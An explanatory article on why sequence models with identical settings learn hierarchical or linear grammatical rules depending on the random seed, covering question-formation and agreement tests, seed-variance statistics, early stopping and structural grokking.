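# Why identically configured sequence models learn different grammatical rules from different random seeds

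## How the test separates two rules that fit the same training data

Sequence models, such as the language models behind today's chatbots, are neural networks that process text as a string of words. They learn from examples, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so the examples alone do not determine how a model will treat a kind of sentence it was not trained on. Researchers use two small English grammar tasks to study what does. In each task, a rule about sentence structure and a rule about word order give the same answer on every training example but different answers on sentences held back for testing. Networks with identical settings and data sometimes follow different rules on those sentences when only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, has changed.

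### Networks, loss and seeds

A neural network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called weights. The transformers that Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained on these tasks in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* have between 12 and 25 million weights, far fewer than a commercial language model.

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that stores what the network retains from the words so far. In many of the experiments on these tasks, one recurrent network (the encoder) reads a statement, and another (the decoder) starts from the encoder's last hidden state and produces the output word by word. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses attention instead of a running summary. At every position, each layer computes a new list of numbers from a weighted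 average over the current word and the words before it. The transformer then outputs, for every word in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In their standard forms, both designs receive a sentence as a string of words with no grammatical structure marked, and neither has a built-in parser.

The training loss is a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the training examples. The usual version adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each correct word:

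loss = −Σ log p(correct word | the words before it)

Giving the correct word a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the loss, while a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each of which tends to lower the loss. Suppose a training question should begin with "does". One network may use word order to give that word a probability of 0.99, and another may reach the same probability using sentence structure. Both add 0.01 to the loss, so this prediction does not favour either rule.

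A random seed is the number a computer starts from when it generates random-looking numbers, and the same seed always yields the same series. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), the seed determined both the initial weights and the order of the training examples, while the architecture, the data and the other settings stayed the same. If two such runs follow different rules, the difference must come from something the seed determined, but changing the weights and the order together does not show which of them mattered.

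### The two tasks and their rules

In the question-formation task, the model turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "can") to the front. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules move "does" and give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

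The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", an example from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). The hierarchical rule groups "my unicorn who doesn't sing" as the subject and moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front, producing "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule uses no grouping and moves the first auxiliary from the left, "doesn't", producing the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

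The other task, tense reinflection, turns a past-tense sentence into the present tense. English past-tense verbs mostly have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network must infer the present-tense verb's number from the rest of the sentence. Under the hierarchical rule the verb agrees with its subject, and under the linear rule it agrees with the most recent noun. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the subject is the singular "zebra" and the most recent noun is the plural "peacocks", so the hierarchical rule gives "smiles" and the linear rule gives "smile". If "peacocks" were singular, both rules would give "smiles".

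McCoy and colleagues added this agreement task because a bias toward the hierarchical rule in questions might come from some peculiarity of questions, such as which short word sequences are common in them. A network with a general bias toward rules based on sentence structure should show that bias on both tasks.

### Where the test came from

According to Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, the linguist Noam Chomsky first pointed out in 1965 that English question formation depends on structure, and he later made it a prominent example for the claim that children bring innate knowledge to language. The argument got its name, the poverty of the stimulus, in 1980. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) set out its steps in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. A learner has to find the correct rule among many candidates, but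 the sentences it hears are too few and too ambiguous to eliminate most of the rivals. Learners still arrive at the correct rule, and it is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do so reliably. The conclusion is that children must have a bias specific to language.

The premises have some support. Yang and colleagues cite a count in which the questions that would decide between the two rules make up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults address to children, and their own count gives 0.22%. Yet children consistently apply the hierarchical rule from about four and a half years of age. Pullum and Scholz doubt that children lack access to the decisive questions. They point to everyday requests such as "Will those who are coming raise their hands?" and to a line by William Blake that many English children hear, "Did He who made the lamb make thee?" *Poverty of the Stimulus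 Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky, 2011) emphasizes that a theory of learning has to explain what speakers know about meaning as well as word order. For example, English speakers know that "Can eagles that fly eat?" asks about the ability to eat and cannot ask about the ability to fly.

Experiments on networks that map one word string to another can test whether a learner without built-in grammar arrives at the hierarchical rule from ambiguous data, though they cannot settle a dispute about meanings. Frank and Mathis (2007) designed such an experiment in *Transformational Networks*. Earlier work had trained a recurrent network to predict the next word of statements and questions, and its predictions seemed to respect sentence structure. Frank and Mathis objected that word prediction does not require the network to relate a question to its statement, which is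 the relation the two rules describe. They gave a small recurrent network 100,000 statements, half with a cue to repeat the statement and half with a cue to turn it into a question. They left out every question whose subject contained a relative clause (a clause such as "who doesn't sing" that modifies a noun). When tested on these missing questions, the network never produced the right sequence of words. It mostly produced questions of the kinds it had trained on, which fit neither rule, so Frank and Mathis used the first word of the output as evidence instead.

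### What training includes and what it leaves out

Later experiments keep this design, and most use data from McCoy, Frank and Linzen's 2018 and 2020 papers. The 2018 paper, *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, rebuilt the design with newer kinds of recurrent network. An artificial grammar with a vocabulary of about 75 words generates the sentences, and every verb in the question data has an explicit auxiliary ("do", "don't", "does" or "doesn't"). *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lists 100,000 training examples and 10,000 examples of the withheld kind for each task. In the question data, half of the training examples require the network to turn a statement into a question, and the other half require it to repeat the statement unchanged. A marker at the end of the statement indicates which output is required.

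| Kind of statement | Example | Copying | Question formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | The newts do see my yak. | in training | in training |
| Relative clause on the object | The newts do see my yak who does fly. | in training | in training |
| Relative clause on the subject | The newts who don't fly do see my yak. | in training | withheld |

When the relative clause modifies the object, it comes at the end, making the sentence right-branching. The main verb's auxiliary is then the first auxiliary, so both rules move the same one. When the clause modifies the subject, it separates the subject from its verb, making the sentence center-embedded. The clause's auxiliary then comes before the main one, so the rules move different auxiliaries. The questions of this kind withheld from training form the generalization set, while the in-distribution test set consists of new sentences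 of the kinds in training. The grammar also varies the position of the main auxiliary by adding phrases such as "by the zebra" to the subject, so that a network cannot succeed by always moving, say, the third word.

The copying task includes center-embedded statements to show the network that subjects can carry relative clauses. Without them, as McCoy and colleagues point out, the training data would support the conclusion that subjects never do. A failure on the withheld questions might then only reflect an unfamiliar type of sentence. In their 2018 data with "do" and "does", copies of such statements make up about a quarter of all training examples. These copies don't show which auxiliary a question would move, so the training data stay ambiguous between the two rules. They do affect which rule a network learns, however, because center-embedded sentences are a strong cause of networks learning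 the hierarchical rule.

In the agreement task, by contrast, training can include subjects with a phrase or relative clause attached, as long as the subject and the distracting noun are both singular or both plural. In the withheld examples, the two nouns differ in number. Because the agreement examples themselves can include center-embedded sentences, this task doesn't need copying. When Qin and colleagues removed the copying examples from the original agreement data, generalization stayed the same.

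### Two measures of accuracy

Experimenters usually check whether the network reproduces the whole output exactly on the in-distribution test set. A network that follows either rule can score 100% here, so they use this score to decide which networks to test further. The behaviour of a network that fails is hard to interpret on withheld sentences, and McCoy and colleagues (2020) set aside a recurrent design that scored below 50%.

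Scoring whole sentences works badly on the generalization set. In the 2018 experiments, the best architecture got only about 13% of the withheld questions exactly right. Networks dropped words, repeated them or confused similar ones, and these errors are unrelated to the choice between the rules. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word of the question, which is the moved auxiliary under either rule. In the agreement task, the equivalent is the form of the main verb ("smiles" or "smile"). Generalization accuracy is the share of withheld examples in which this word matches the hierarchical rule.

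To make the first word decisive, the researchers exclude test sentences in which both auxiliaries are the same. They also exclude those in which one auxiliary is singular and the other plural. In "The newts that the yak doesn't see do fly", for example, a network could choose "do" because "newts" is plural, without having identified the main clause.

The first word alone is limited evidence of which rule a network has learned. McCoy and colleagues sorted the complete questions from 100 networks of the only design whose questions usually began with the right auxiliary. In 48% of the outputs, the network put the main auxiliary at the front and made at most one deletion inside the sentence. Only 3% also removed that auxiliary from its old position, as the hierarchical rule requires. In 24%, the network removed the other auxiliary instead, producing strings like "could his newt who giggle could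 swim". Neither rule produces this error, and a well-known study of English-speaking children found no instances of it.

In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) found that a standard transformer favoured the linear rule when scored on complete questions but the hierarchical rule when scored on first words. They report agreement with each rule separately because many other rules are possible, so the two scores need not add up to 100%. A high first-word score is good evidence of which auxiliary a network selects, but weaker evidence that it gets the whole transformation right.

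### Reading a score

A generalization accuracy of 100% on the question task means that the network began every withheld question with the main verb's auxiliary. A score of 0% means that it never did, which is just as systematic, because a network without any rule would sometimes produce the right word by chance. For most models in McCoy and colleagues' 2020 experiments, more than 98% of the first words were one of the two auxiliaries in the statement, so a network that didn't move the main auxiliary was almost always moving the first auxiliary. The same reasoning applies to the agreement task, where most errors were the right verb with the wrong ending. Qin and colleagues count a run as committed to a rule when its score is above 95% or below 5%.

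Random guessing among the four auxiliaries gives about 25% accuracy on questions, and Qin and colleagues take scores near that level as a sign that the network follows neither rule. On the agreement task, random guessing would be right about half the time, because a present-tense verb has only two forms.

A score of 50% is nearly uninterpretable on its own. If it is an average over ten networks, five may follow the hierarchical rule throughout and five the linear rule, or all ten may be right on half of the sentences. Only the first case is a split between seeds. Ahuja and colleagues saw such a split in their transformers, which averaged roughly 75% on English questions over five seeds, with some seeds at 100% and others well below that.

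Even a single network can score 50% for several reasons. It may apply each rule to some of the sentences. It may have learned that a singular subject takes "does" or "doesn't" and then guess between the two. Or its success may depend on the particular words, as Frank and Mathis found. Their network gave the correct auxiliary an average activation of 0.45, which can be read as a probability, but the activation was almost zero when the correct word was "can" and much higher for the other targets. Repeating the simulation from different initial weights gave similar results, so the mixture was within each network rather than between seeds.

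## Final scores across many seeds

Researchers have to train the same design many times, changing only the seed, to find out how often it learns each rule. The simplest experiments score each copy once, at the end of training. These scores differ greatly between seeds in some types of network and almost not at all in others.

### The 1,200 networks of 2018

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained 100 recurrent networks for each combination of six architectures and two artificial languages. The six architectures used three kinds of recurrent unit, each with and without attention. A recurrent unit updates the network's hidden state after each word. A simple recurrent network (SRN) recomputes the whole state each time. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) also has gates, and it stores a second list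 of numbers alongside the hidden state. Attention gave the decoder access to the encoder's hidden state at every word of the statement, not only the last.

Training lasted only 30,000 batches of five examples, slightly more than one pass through the 120,000 training sentences. Five of the six architectures got more than 94% of the in-distribution test sentences exactly right. The SRN without attention got almost none exactly right, mainly because it replaced words with others of the same part of speech.

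On the withheld questions, the networks differed both between architectures and between seeds:

| Recurrent unit | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| SRN | little preference for either auxiliary | little preference for either auxiliary |
| GRU | first auxiliary nearly 100% of the time | strong preference for the main auxiliary, but not in every network |
| LSTM | first auxiliary nearly 100% of the time for most seeds | the same for most seeds, but one network almost always chose the main auxiliary |

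The exceptional LSTM had the same design and training data as the LSTMs that followed the linear rule. An LSTM with attention can therefore learn to pick the main auxiliary from these data, although it rarely does. Because of this network, McCoy and colleagues recommended looking at many initializations before describing an architecture. A researcher who trained only that one would have concluded that LSTMs tend to learn the hierarchical rule.

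One of the two languages used the auxiliaries "can", "could", "will" and "would", which keep the same form with every subject, and the other used "do", "don't", "does" and "doesn't", which agree with the subject. All six architectures were significantly more likely to choose the main auxiliary in the language with agreement (p < 0.01). McCoy and colleagues had predicted this, because agreement is a clue to sentence structure. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks", the main auxiliary is the plural "do" because its subject is "walruses", even though the singular "newt" is closer. Such sentences occur in the copying task, so the training data remain ambiguous.

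Part of the increase for the SRNs may come simply from better guessing. These networks often produced an auxiliary that was not in the statement. In the agreement language, a network that had learned only agreement could guess between two auxiliaries instead of four, which would raise its score from 25% to 50%. Better guessing can't explain the increase for the GRUs and LSTMs, because they almost always chose one of the two auxiliaries in the statement.

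### Medians and ranges in the 2020 experiments

For their 2020 paper, McCoy and colleagues trained over 3,500 networks, with 100 seeds for each of the main comparisons. They also distinguished two kinds of attention. In location-based attention, the decoder's previous state and output determine how much weight each input word gets. Content-based attention also uses the encoder's hidden states. By this definition, the 2018 networks had location-based attention.

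The paper reports only medians. For generalization accuracy they were:

| Recurrent unit | Attention | Questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | location-based | 43% | 0% |
| SRN | content-based | 64% | 0% |
| GRU | none | 1% | 4% |
| GRU | location-based | 78% | 0% |
| GRU | content-based | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM | none | 2% | 4% |
| LSTM | location-based | 5% | 0% |
| LSTM | content-based | 1% | 0% |

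The SRN without attention is missing because it failed the in-distribution test. The GRU with location-based attention again favoured the main auxiliary, while the LSTM with location-based attention again favoured the first auxiliary. The main contrast from 2018 therefore held at a learning rate ten times lower.

Scores from different seeds varied widely around some of these medians. The 100 SRNs with content-based attention had a median of 64% on questions, but ranged from 17% to 90%. According to the project's website, *rnn hierarchical biases*, these SRNs almost always chose the right auxiliary when the noun modified by the relative clause was the subject of the clause's verb, as in "that does laugh", but almost always chose the wrong one when the noun was the object, as in "that the yaks do see". Neither the hierarchical nor the linear rule makes this distinction, so most of these SRNs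 were probably following some other heuristic.

Medians are also a poor summary when networks do split between two rules. Suppose 49 of 100 networks score 100% and the other 51 score 0%. The median is 0%, but it would be 100% if two more networks had succeeded. A rare exception like the LSTM of 2018 has practically no effect on the median. The mean is more stable, since two more successes raise it by only two percentage points, but networks can average 50% without splitting between two rules. Counting the networks that score near 0%, near 100% and in between avoids both problems, and the website lists the individual results needed to do this.

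The same issue arises outside grammar. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of several sizes on addition, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes the scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster. As the networks got larger, the most common score jumped suddenly, while the share of networks scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually. Zhao and colleagues point out that a result from one seed, or an average of a few, will probably be close to the most common score. A small change in the odds of success can therefore look like a sharp change in what networks are able to learn. The clusters remained when they measured performance using the loss instead of exact-match accuracy, so strict scoring did not create them.

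By contrast, the 2020 networks hardly differed on the agreement task. According to the website, all the designs in the table almost always produced the verb form that the linear rule predicts, and often the entire sentence. Even the GRUs that mostly chose the main auxiliary in questions did this, so McCoy and colleagues do not conclude that those GRUs have a general bias toward sentence structure.

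On the website, McCoy and colleagues suggest that pairs of neighbouring words may be the reason, though they did not test this. In the ambiguous training data, a present-tense verb always matches the noun just before it. To write "the quail near your vultures amuses your yak", a network has to produce "vultures amuses", a pair that never occurs in training. The linear rule never requires a new pair of this kind. If networks rely on word pairs, that would push nearly all seeds toward the linear rule here, but could favour the main auxiliary on questions.

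### The tree-structured model

Only one design in the 2020 experiments favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks. McCoy and colleagues built its encoder and decoder around each sentence's parse tree, a diagram of which words group together, and supplied the correct tree with every example. The encoder combines the lists of numbers for two neighbouring parts of a sentence into one list for the larger part they form, and repeats this until a single list represents the whole sentence. The decoder does the reverse, splitting each part in two until it reaches individual words.

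The median score over 100 seeds was 99% on questions and 94% on agreement. The model got every word right in 69% of the withheld questions, while every other design did so in almost none.

When McCoy and colleagues trained a tree-based network on data that clearly supported the linear rule, it learned that rule, with 100% accuracy on first words and 99% on main verbs. So the tree structure biased the network toward the hierarchical rule, but different data could override that bias.

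The preference depended on having the correct trees and building the computation around them:

- With trees that always branch to the right, whatever the grammar of the sentence, the medians fell to 5% on questions and 7% on agreement.
- An ordinary GRU that received the correct trees as brackets in the text reached 35% on questions and 0% on agreement.
- A model with a tree-based encoder and an ordinary decoder scored 13% on questions. The reverse combination chose the main auxiliary 90% of the time but failed the in-distribution test.
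- The Ordered Neurons LSTM, whose design encourages it to form its own tree-like groupings, scored 5% on both tasks.

The tree-structured model's results show that a strong enough built-in preference can lead most seeds to the same rule, in this case the hierarchical one. Its median scores were about 99% on questions and 94% on agreement, so at least half of the networks did that well or better on each task, though a minority could still have failed.

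### Transformers that barely varied

Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained three-layer transformers on both tasks, with ten copies from different seeds. Every design they tested had a mean whole-sentence accuracy of at least 95% on in-distribution questions. On the withheld questions, the transformers' median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, with "virtually no variability" between seeds. Changing the learning rate did not alter this. Some recurrent networks did better. For example, a GRU with one form of attention had a median of 32.9%. On the agreement task, the transformers and the recurrent networks all favoured the linear rule.

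Petty and Frank added two tasks with the same logic. One was to negate a sentence by inserting "not" before the main verb. During training, the main clause of every negated sentence came first, as in "The bird will not sing because the cat will swim", so the main verb was also the first verb. On withheld sentences where the other clause came first, every type of network put "not" in the wrong clause nearly every time. The other task was to work out whom "himself" refers to in sentences like "The boy by the king sees himself". The transformers and GRUs overwhelmingly chose the nearest noun, "king", but the median LSTM without attention correctly chose "boy" 65.8% of the time.

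Ambiguous data are therefore not enough to make seeds disagree. Some combinations of network and task lead almost every run to the linear rule, and only some produce a mixture. Transformers do not always learn the linear rule, either. Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers differed between seeds on the same question task, and Murty and colleagues found transformers that learned the hierarchical rule after longer training. Researchers still disagree about why the early transformers learned the linear rule so uniformly. The main candidate explanations are training length and training objective.

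### How many runs are enough

Ten runs are enough to identify the usual outcome, but they can easily miss a rare one. If each run independently has a probability p of ending with the hierarchical rule, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an outcome occurs in 1% of runs, roughly the frequency of the exceptional LSTM, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The chance rises to 63% with 100 runs and 95% with about 300. The 1% is itself very uncertain, because one success in 100 runs is compatible with true rates from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

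The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate of an outcome that no run produced. If the true rate were 26%, ten runs would all miss the outcome about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. A complete miss would be less likely at higher rates, so by the usual 95% standard, zero out of ten is compatible with any true rate up to about 26%. Petty and Frank's ten runs are good evidence that most transformers trained in their way follow the linear rule, but one in ten could still do otherwise. Their checks at other learning rates make a high rate of exceptions less plausible.

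Small samples are even less informative about the proportions of a split. Suppose that three of five runs follow the hierarchical rule. A common measure of the uncertainty is Wilson's interval, which contains every true rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here the interval runs from about 23% to 88%. At the lower end, for example, the standard error is √(0.23 × 0.77/5), or 0.19, and 1.96 times that is 0.37, the distance from 0.23 to the observed 0.60. A more cautious exact method gives 15% to 95%. With either interval, the hierarchical rule could be the exception or the norm.

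| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1% outcome | Highest plausible rate if no run shows an outcome | 95% interval if 60% of runs show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 45% | 23% to 88% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 31% to 83% |
| 50 | 39% | 6% | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% | 50% to 69% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% | 54% to 65% |

Comparing two conditions takes even more runs. If four of five networks were hierarchical with one training set and only one of five with another, the difference could still be due to chance. Randomly dividing those ten networks into two groups of five would produce a gap at least as large about 21% of the time. With 100 networks per language, as in the 2018 experiments, much smaller differences become detectable.

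All of this assumes that each network clearly follows one rule or the other, but the SRNs did not. Training with more seeds would measure how SRN scores vary more precisely, but it would not show which heuristic produces those scores.

### Initial weights or the order of examples

When two seeds lead to different rules, the cause could be the initial weights, the order of the examples or the combination. No one seems to have separated these causes for question formation or verb agreement. The 2018 paper refers to different "initializations", but in the 2020 experiments the seed set both the weights and the order. The documentation for the project's code, also called *rnn hierarchical biases*, lists a single seed option, so the standard commands cannot fix the weights and change only the order. Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 seeds on these tasks, and their runs also differ in both.

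Researchers can separate the effects of initial weights and example order by training a model on every combination of the two. Runs with the same weights should end up alike if the weights decide the outcome, and runs with the same order should end up alike if the order does. If neither pattern appears, the outcome depends on the specific combination of weights and order.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge and colleagues studied a related problem. They adapted an already trained language model to several classification tasks, using every combination of a set of weight seeds and a set of order seeds. The two factors contributed about equally to the variation in validation scores, and fixing either one reduced the spread only slightly. But they varied only the initial weights of the final layer, and they measured performance on each task's validation data. On comparable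 data for the grammar problem, the competing rules would both score 100%.

An older experiment, *Memorize or generalize?* (2018), is more closely related because it tests generalization to new combinations. Recurrent networks learned to look up strings in tables and to chain several lookups together. In one version, 5.55% of 7,000 networks got more than 90% of the withheld chains right. At that rate, an experiment with ten runs would find no successful network more than half the time. The researchers then trained 1,000 more networks from the initial weights of one that had generalized perfectly. They concluded that the random order of the tasks was the determining factor, so good initial weights did not guarantee success.

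*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for a combined effect of initial weights and data order. It studies networks that train on one body of data (pretraining) and then on another (fine-tuning). In an experiment that paired seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how the networks generalized. The researchers then recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten pretraining seeds. A seed's original score barely correlated with how well its weights did with other orders (−0.12) or how well its order did with other weights (0.02). Success therefore seemed to depend on the pairing of weights and order, but with only one run per combination, the experiment can't distinguish a true effect of the pairing from any randomness that remained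 after both were fixed.

These results make it unlikely that some initial weights already contain the hierarchical rule, but results on the grammar tasks could differ. The missing experiment could test every combination of ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders in 100 runs, as many as McCoy and colleagues trained for each design.

### What one score per network leaves out

Even 100 final scores don't show what each network did earlier in training or would have done later. The choice of the final moment is also somewhat arbitrary. In the 2020 experiments, training stopped after three evaluations in a row without improvement on the validation set, once it had run for at least 30,000 batches. The code then kept the weights from the evaluation with the highest validation accuracy. Both rules give the same answers on the validation sentences, so this procedure can't favour either rule.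 If a network changes rules while its validation accuracy stays level, its final score depends partly on which moment the code saved.

Qin and colleagues found that transformers change in this way. They measured generalization accuracy every 2,000 training steps and saw it rise and fall sharply in many runs, long after in-distribution accuracy had levelled off. A final score of 60% from such a run may capture only a brief stage between much higher and much lower scores. On the original question data, every run was at 0% shortly after the training loss had levelled off, and the seeds diverged only later. If they had scored their networks only at that point, they would have found only linear networks and no difference between seeds.

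## How runs change with longer training

Murty and colleagues (2023) kept training transformers long after their in-distribution accuracy had stopped improving, and many switched from the linear rule to the hierarchical rule. They called this late change structural grokking. The mix of rules across seeds therefore depends on when researchers measure it, and runs that follow different rules at one point in training might follow the same rule later.

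### Longer runs at five depths

Murty and colleagues used decoder-only transformers, which have no separate encoder and process the statement and the question as one string. The networks learned to predict every word of the string, including the statement, and later experiments showed that predicting the statement matters. The networks had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers, with ten seeds at each depth, and trained for 300,000 steps on both grammar tasks.

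Longer training brought the mean generalization accuracy across seeds to 80%, and several seeds came close to 100%. Networks of intermediate depth did better than very shallow or very deep ones. Ahuja et al. and Qin et al. later followed this study in using six layers for questions and four for agreement.

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds and saw the same delay. Their networks typically reached 100% on in-distribution sentences long before they scored high on the withheld ones. After 300,000 steps, the average was roughly 75% on agreement and 76% on English questions. Five scores of 0% or 100% can average 60% or 80% but nothing in between, so at least one network must have ended with a mixed score on questions.

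A high score on the agreement task is weaker evidence for the hierarchical rule. In these data the first noun is always the subject of the main verb, so a network could get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun. Ahuja and colleagues checked for this on a simplified version of the task by scoring all the verbs in a sentence, including those in relative clauses. A network that made every verb agree with the first noun would get 33% of the sentences right, and their transformers did substantially better.

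### What early stopping hides

In 2020, McCoy and colleagues used early stopping, which ends training once validation accuracy stops improving. On these tasks, early stopping can end a run before the network changes rules. Murty and colleagues argued that earlier studies had missed the hierarchical rule in transformers because they stopped training too soon.

In Ahuja and colleagues' results, accuracy depends heavily on when training stops. After about 9,000 steps, a question model got 5% of the withheld questions right. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from step 15,000 scored 30%, and the average over five seeds at the end of training was 76%. Each step used eight examples, so the model that scored 5% had not yet gone through all 100,000 training examples. A full run goes through them 24 times, for a total of 2.4 million, compared with 150,000 for the recurrent networks of 2018.

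Early stopping can also hide differences between seeds, as it would have in Qin and colleagues' runs. It might explain why Petty and Frank's transformers barely varied, but it can't be the whole explanation. Those networks were trained to predict only the output, and when Ahuja and colleagues trained such networks for the full 300,000 steps on the question task, none of the five seeds reached 100%.

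### Ordinary grokking

The name "structural grokking" comes from an effect that Power and colleagues reported in 2022. A network learns a small set of arithmetic examples perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones for thousands of steps. Then, as *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes, the network abruptly gets almost all the new ones right.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network when it learns modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Harsha and Nikhil (2024), in *Grokking*, a university course page, summarize the three phases:

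- **Memorization:** For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network learns the training answers by heart.
- **Circuit formation:** Until about pass 9,400, it builds a general method for addition, while its performance on new sums stays poor.
- **Cleanup:** Until about pass 14,000, it sheds the memorized answers, and only now does its performance on new sums jump.

Weight decay, a setting that constantly pushes the weights toward zero, causes the model to replace memorized answers with a general method, because the general method needs smaller weights.

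Structural grokking starts from a general rule rather than from memorization. The in-distribution test set consists of new sentences, so a network that scores 100% on it has done more than memorize its training data. With longer training, the network replaces its first general rule with another.

| | Ordinary grokking | Structural grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, before the change | correct | correct |
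| New examples of the same kinds, before the change | no better than chance | correct |
| What the network relies on at first | memorized answers | the linear rule |
| Where accuracy rises late | new examples of the same kinds | examples of the withheld kind |

A standard test set therefore reveals the delay in ordinary grokking but not in structural grokking.

Sri Harsha, who co-wrote the course page, concludes that the two effects are the same phenomenon and differ mainly in the task. Both involve a long delay after the network has fitted its training data. But the account of modular addition does not carry over easily to grammatical rules. In modular addition, the sum of the squared weights falls sharply during cleanup. Harsha and Nikhil report that in Murty and colleagues' experiments the weights grew during training, and the size of the weights did not predict which networks would learn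 the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues distinguish the two effects but suspect a common pattern, in which training becomes unstable while two ways of fitting the data compete.

### What counts as a success

Murty and colleagues compared network depths by counting the seeds whose generalization accuracy eventually exceeded 80%. Most seeds did so at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep networks mostly failed. With ten seeds per depth, the shares are rough estimates. Eight successes out of ten, for example, would be compatible with true rates from about 49% to 94% by the Wilson interval. Such data can show that intermediate depths do better than the extremes, but can't identify the best depth.

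Because the measure counts runs that "eventually" cross the threshold, a run passes even if it later falls back to 20%. The share of successful runs therefore cannot fall as training continues, so this measure cannot show that longer training made results worse.

A run whose accuracy swings has many chances to exceed an accuracy threshold. Suppose a researcher tests such a run every 2,000 steps, or 150 times in 300,000 steps, and it has a 1% chance of being above 80% at each test. If the tests were independent, the chance of exceeding 80% at least once would be 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

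The threshold is also lenient. A network that scores 81% begins about one in five withheld questions with the wrong word, whereas Qin and colleagues require more than 95% to count a run as committed to the hierarchical rule. A stricter test could require a run to stay above 95% for the last 50,000 steps. Some seeds that now count as successes would probably fail that test, but the mean of 80% and the near-perfect seeds show that the lenient threshold did not create the effect.

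A ten-layer network that has not crossed 80% by step 300,000 may need more time, or it may never change. Ahuja and colleagues do not explore why deep networks fail, and they say it remains unclear why networks learn the hierarchical rule late.

### The curves on the original question data

Qin and colleagues plotted the accuracy of many runs throughout training on the original question data. They give the number of runs as 30 in one part of their appendix and 50 in another.

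Training loss, in-distribution accuracy and generalization accuracy take similar paths in all runs until the loss levels off. At that point every network follows the linear rule, including those that later adopt the hierarchical rule. It is therefore unlikely that some networks adopt the hierarchical rule from the outset because of lucky initial weights, though the initial weights may still affect what happens later.

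Generalization accuracy then starts to rise, at different times in different runs. In many runs it swings up and down by large amounts instead of rising steadily.

Some runs keep swinging between the two rules even as the learning rate falls. The learning rate controls the size of each change to the weights, and Qin and colleagues lowered it linearly during training. If it ended at zero, as is common, the rate at step 270,000 was a tenth of its initial value. Swings at that stage suggest that the two rules were closely balanced in these networks, so that small changes in the weights could switch a network from one rule to the other. The falling learning rate also makes the final scores harder to interpret, because a curve may flatten near the end when the weights have almost stopped changing, even if the network has not settled on a rule.

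Some final scores are far from both 0% and 100%. Qin and colleagues found clear clusters at the two extremes only after excluding unstable runs, whose accuracy kept changing a lot between checkpoints. Sorting seeds by which of two rules they learned works for the runs that settled, but the others need a separate description, such as the share of checkpoints at which each rule dominated.

Runs differ so much that a few curves can easily mislead. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports an example from ordinary grokking. In single runs, the number of processor threads seemed to decide whether a network grokked, and using a graphics processor seemed to suppress grokking. Both apparent effects disappeared when the researchers compared many seeds.

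### Does longer training reduce the split?

If most runs eventually learn the hierarchical rule, one might expect longer training to make seeds more alike. A simple model shows why that is only partly true. The model is an illustration and not a finding. Suppose that every run starts with the linear rule and a score of 0, jumps to a score of 1 (that is, 100%) at some point, and stays there. When a share p of the runs has switched, the mean score is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is:

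variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(0 − p)² = p(1 − p)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives the spread in percentage points. The chance that two randomly chosen runs follow different rules is 2p(1 − p).

| Share of runs that have switched | Variance | Standard deviation | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 points | 0% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 30 points | 18% |
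| 50% | 0.25 | 50 points | 50% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 40 points | 32% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 30 points | 18% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 points | 0% |

In this model, longer training first creates the split and then removes it. Disagreement between runs is largest when half have switched and becomes small again only when nearly all have. With 80% switched, the standard deviation is still four fifths of its maximum.

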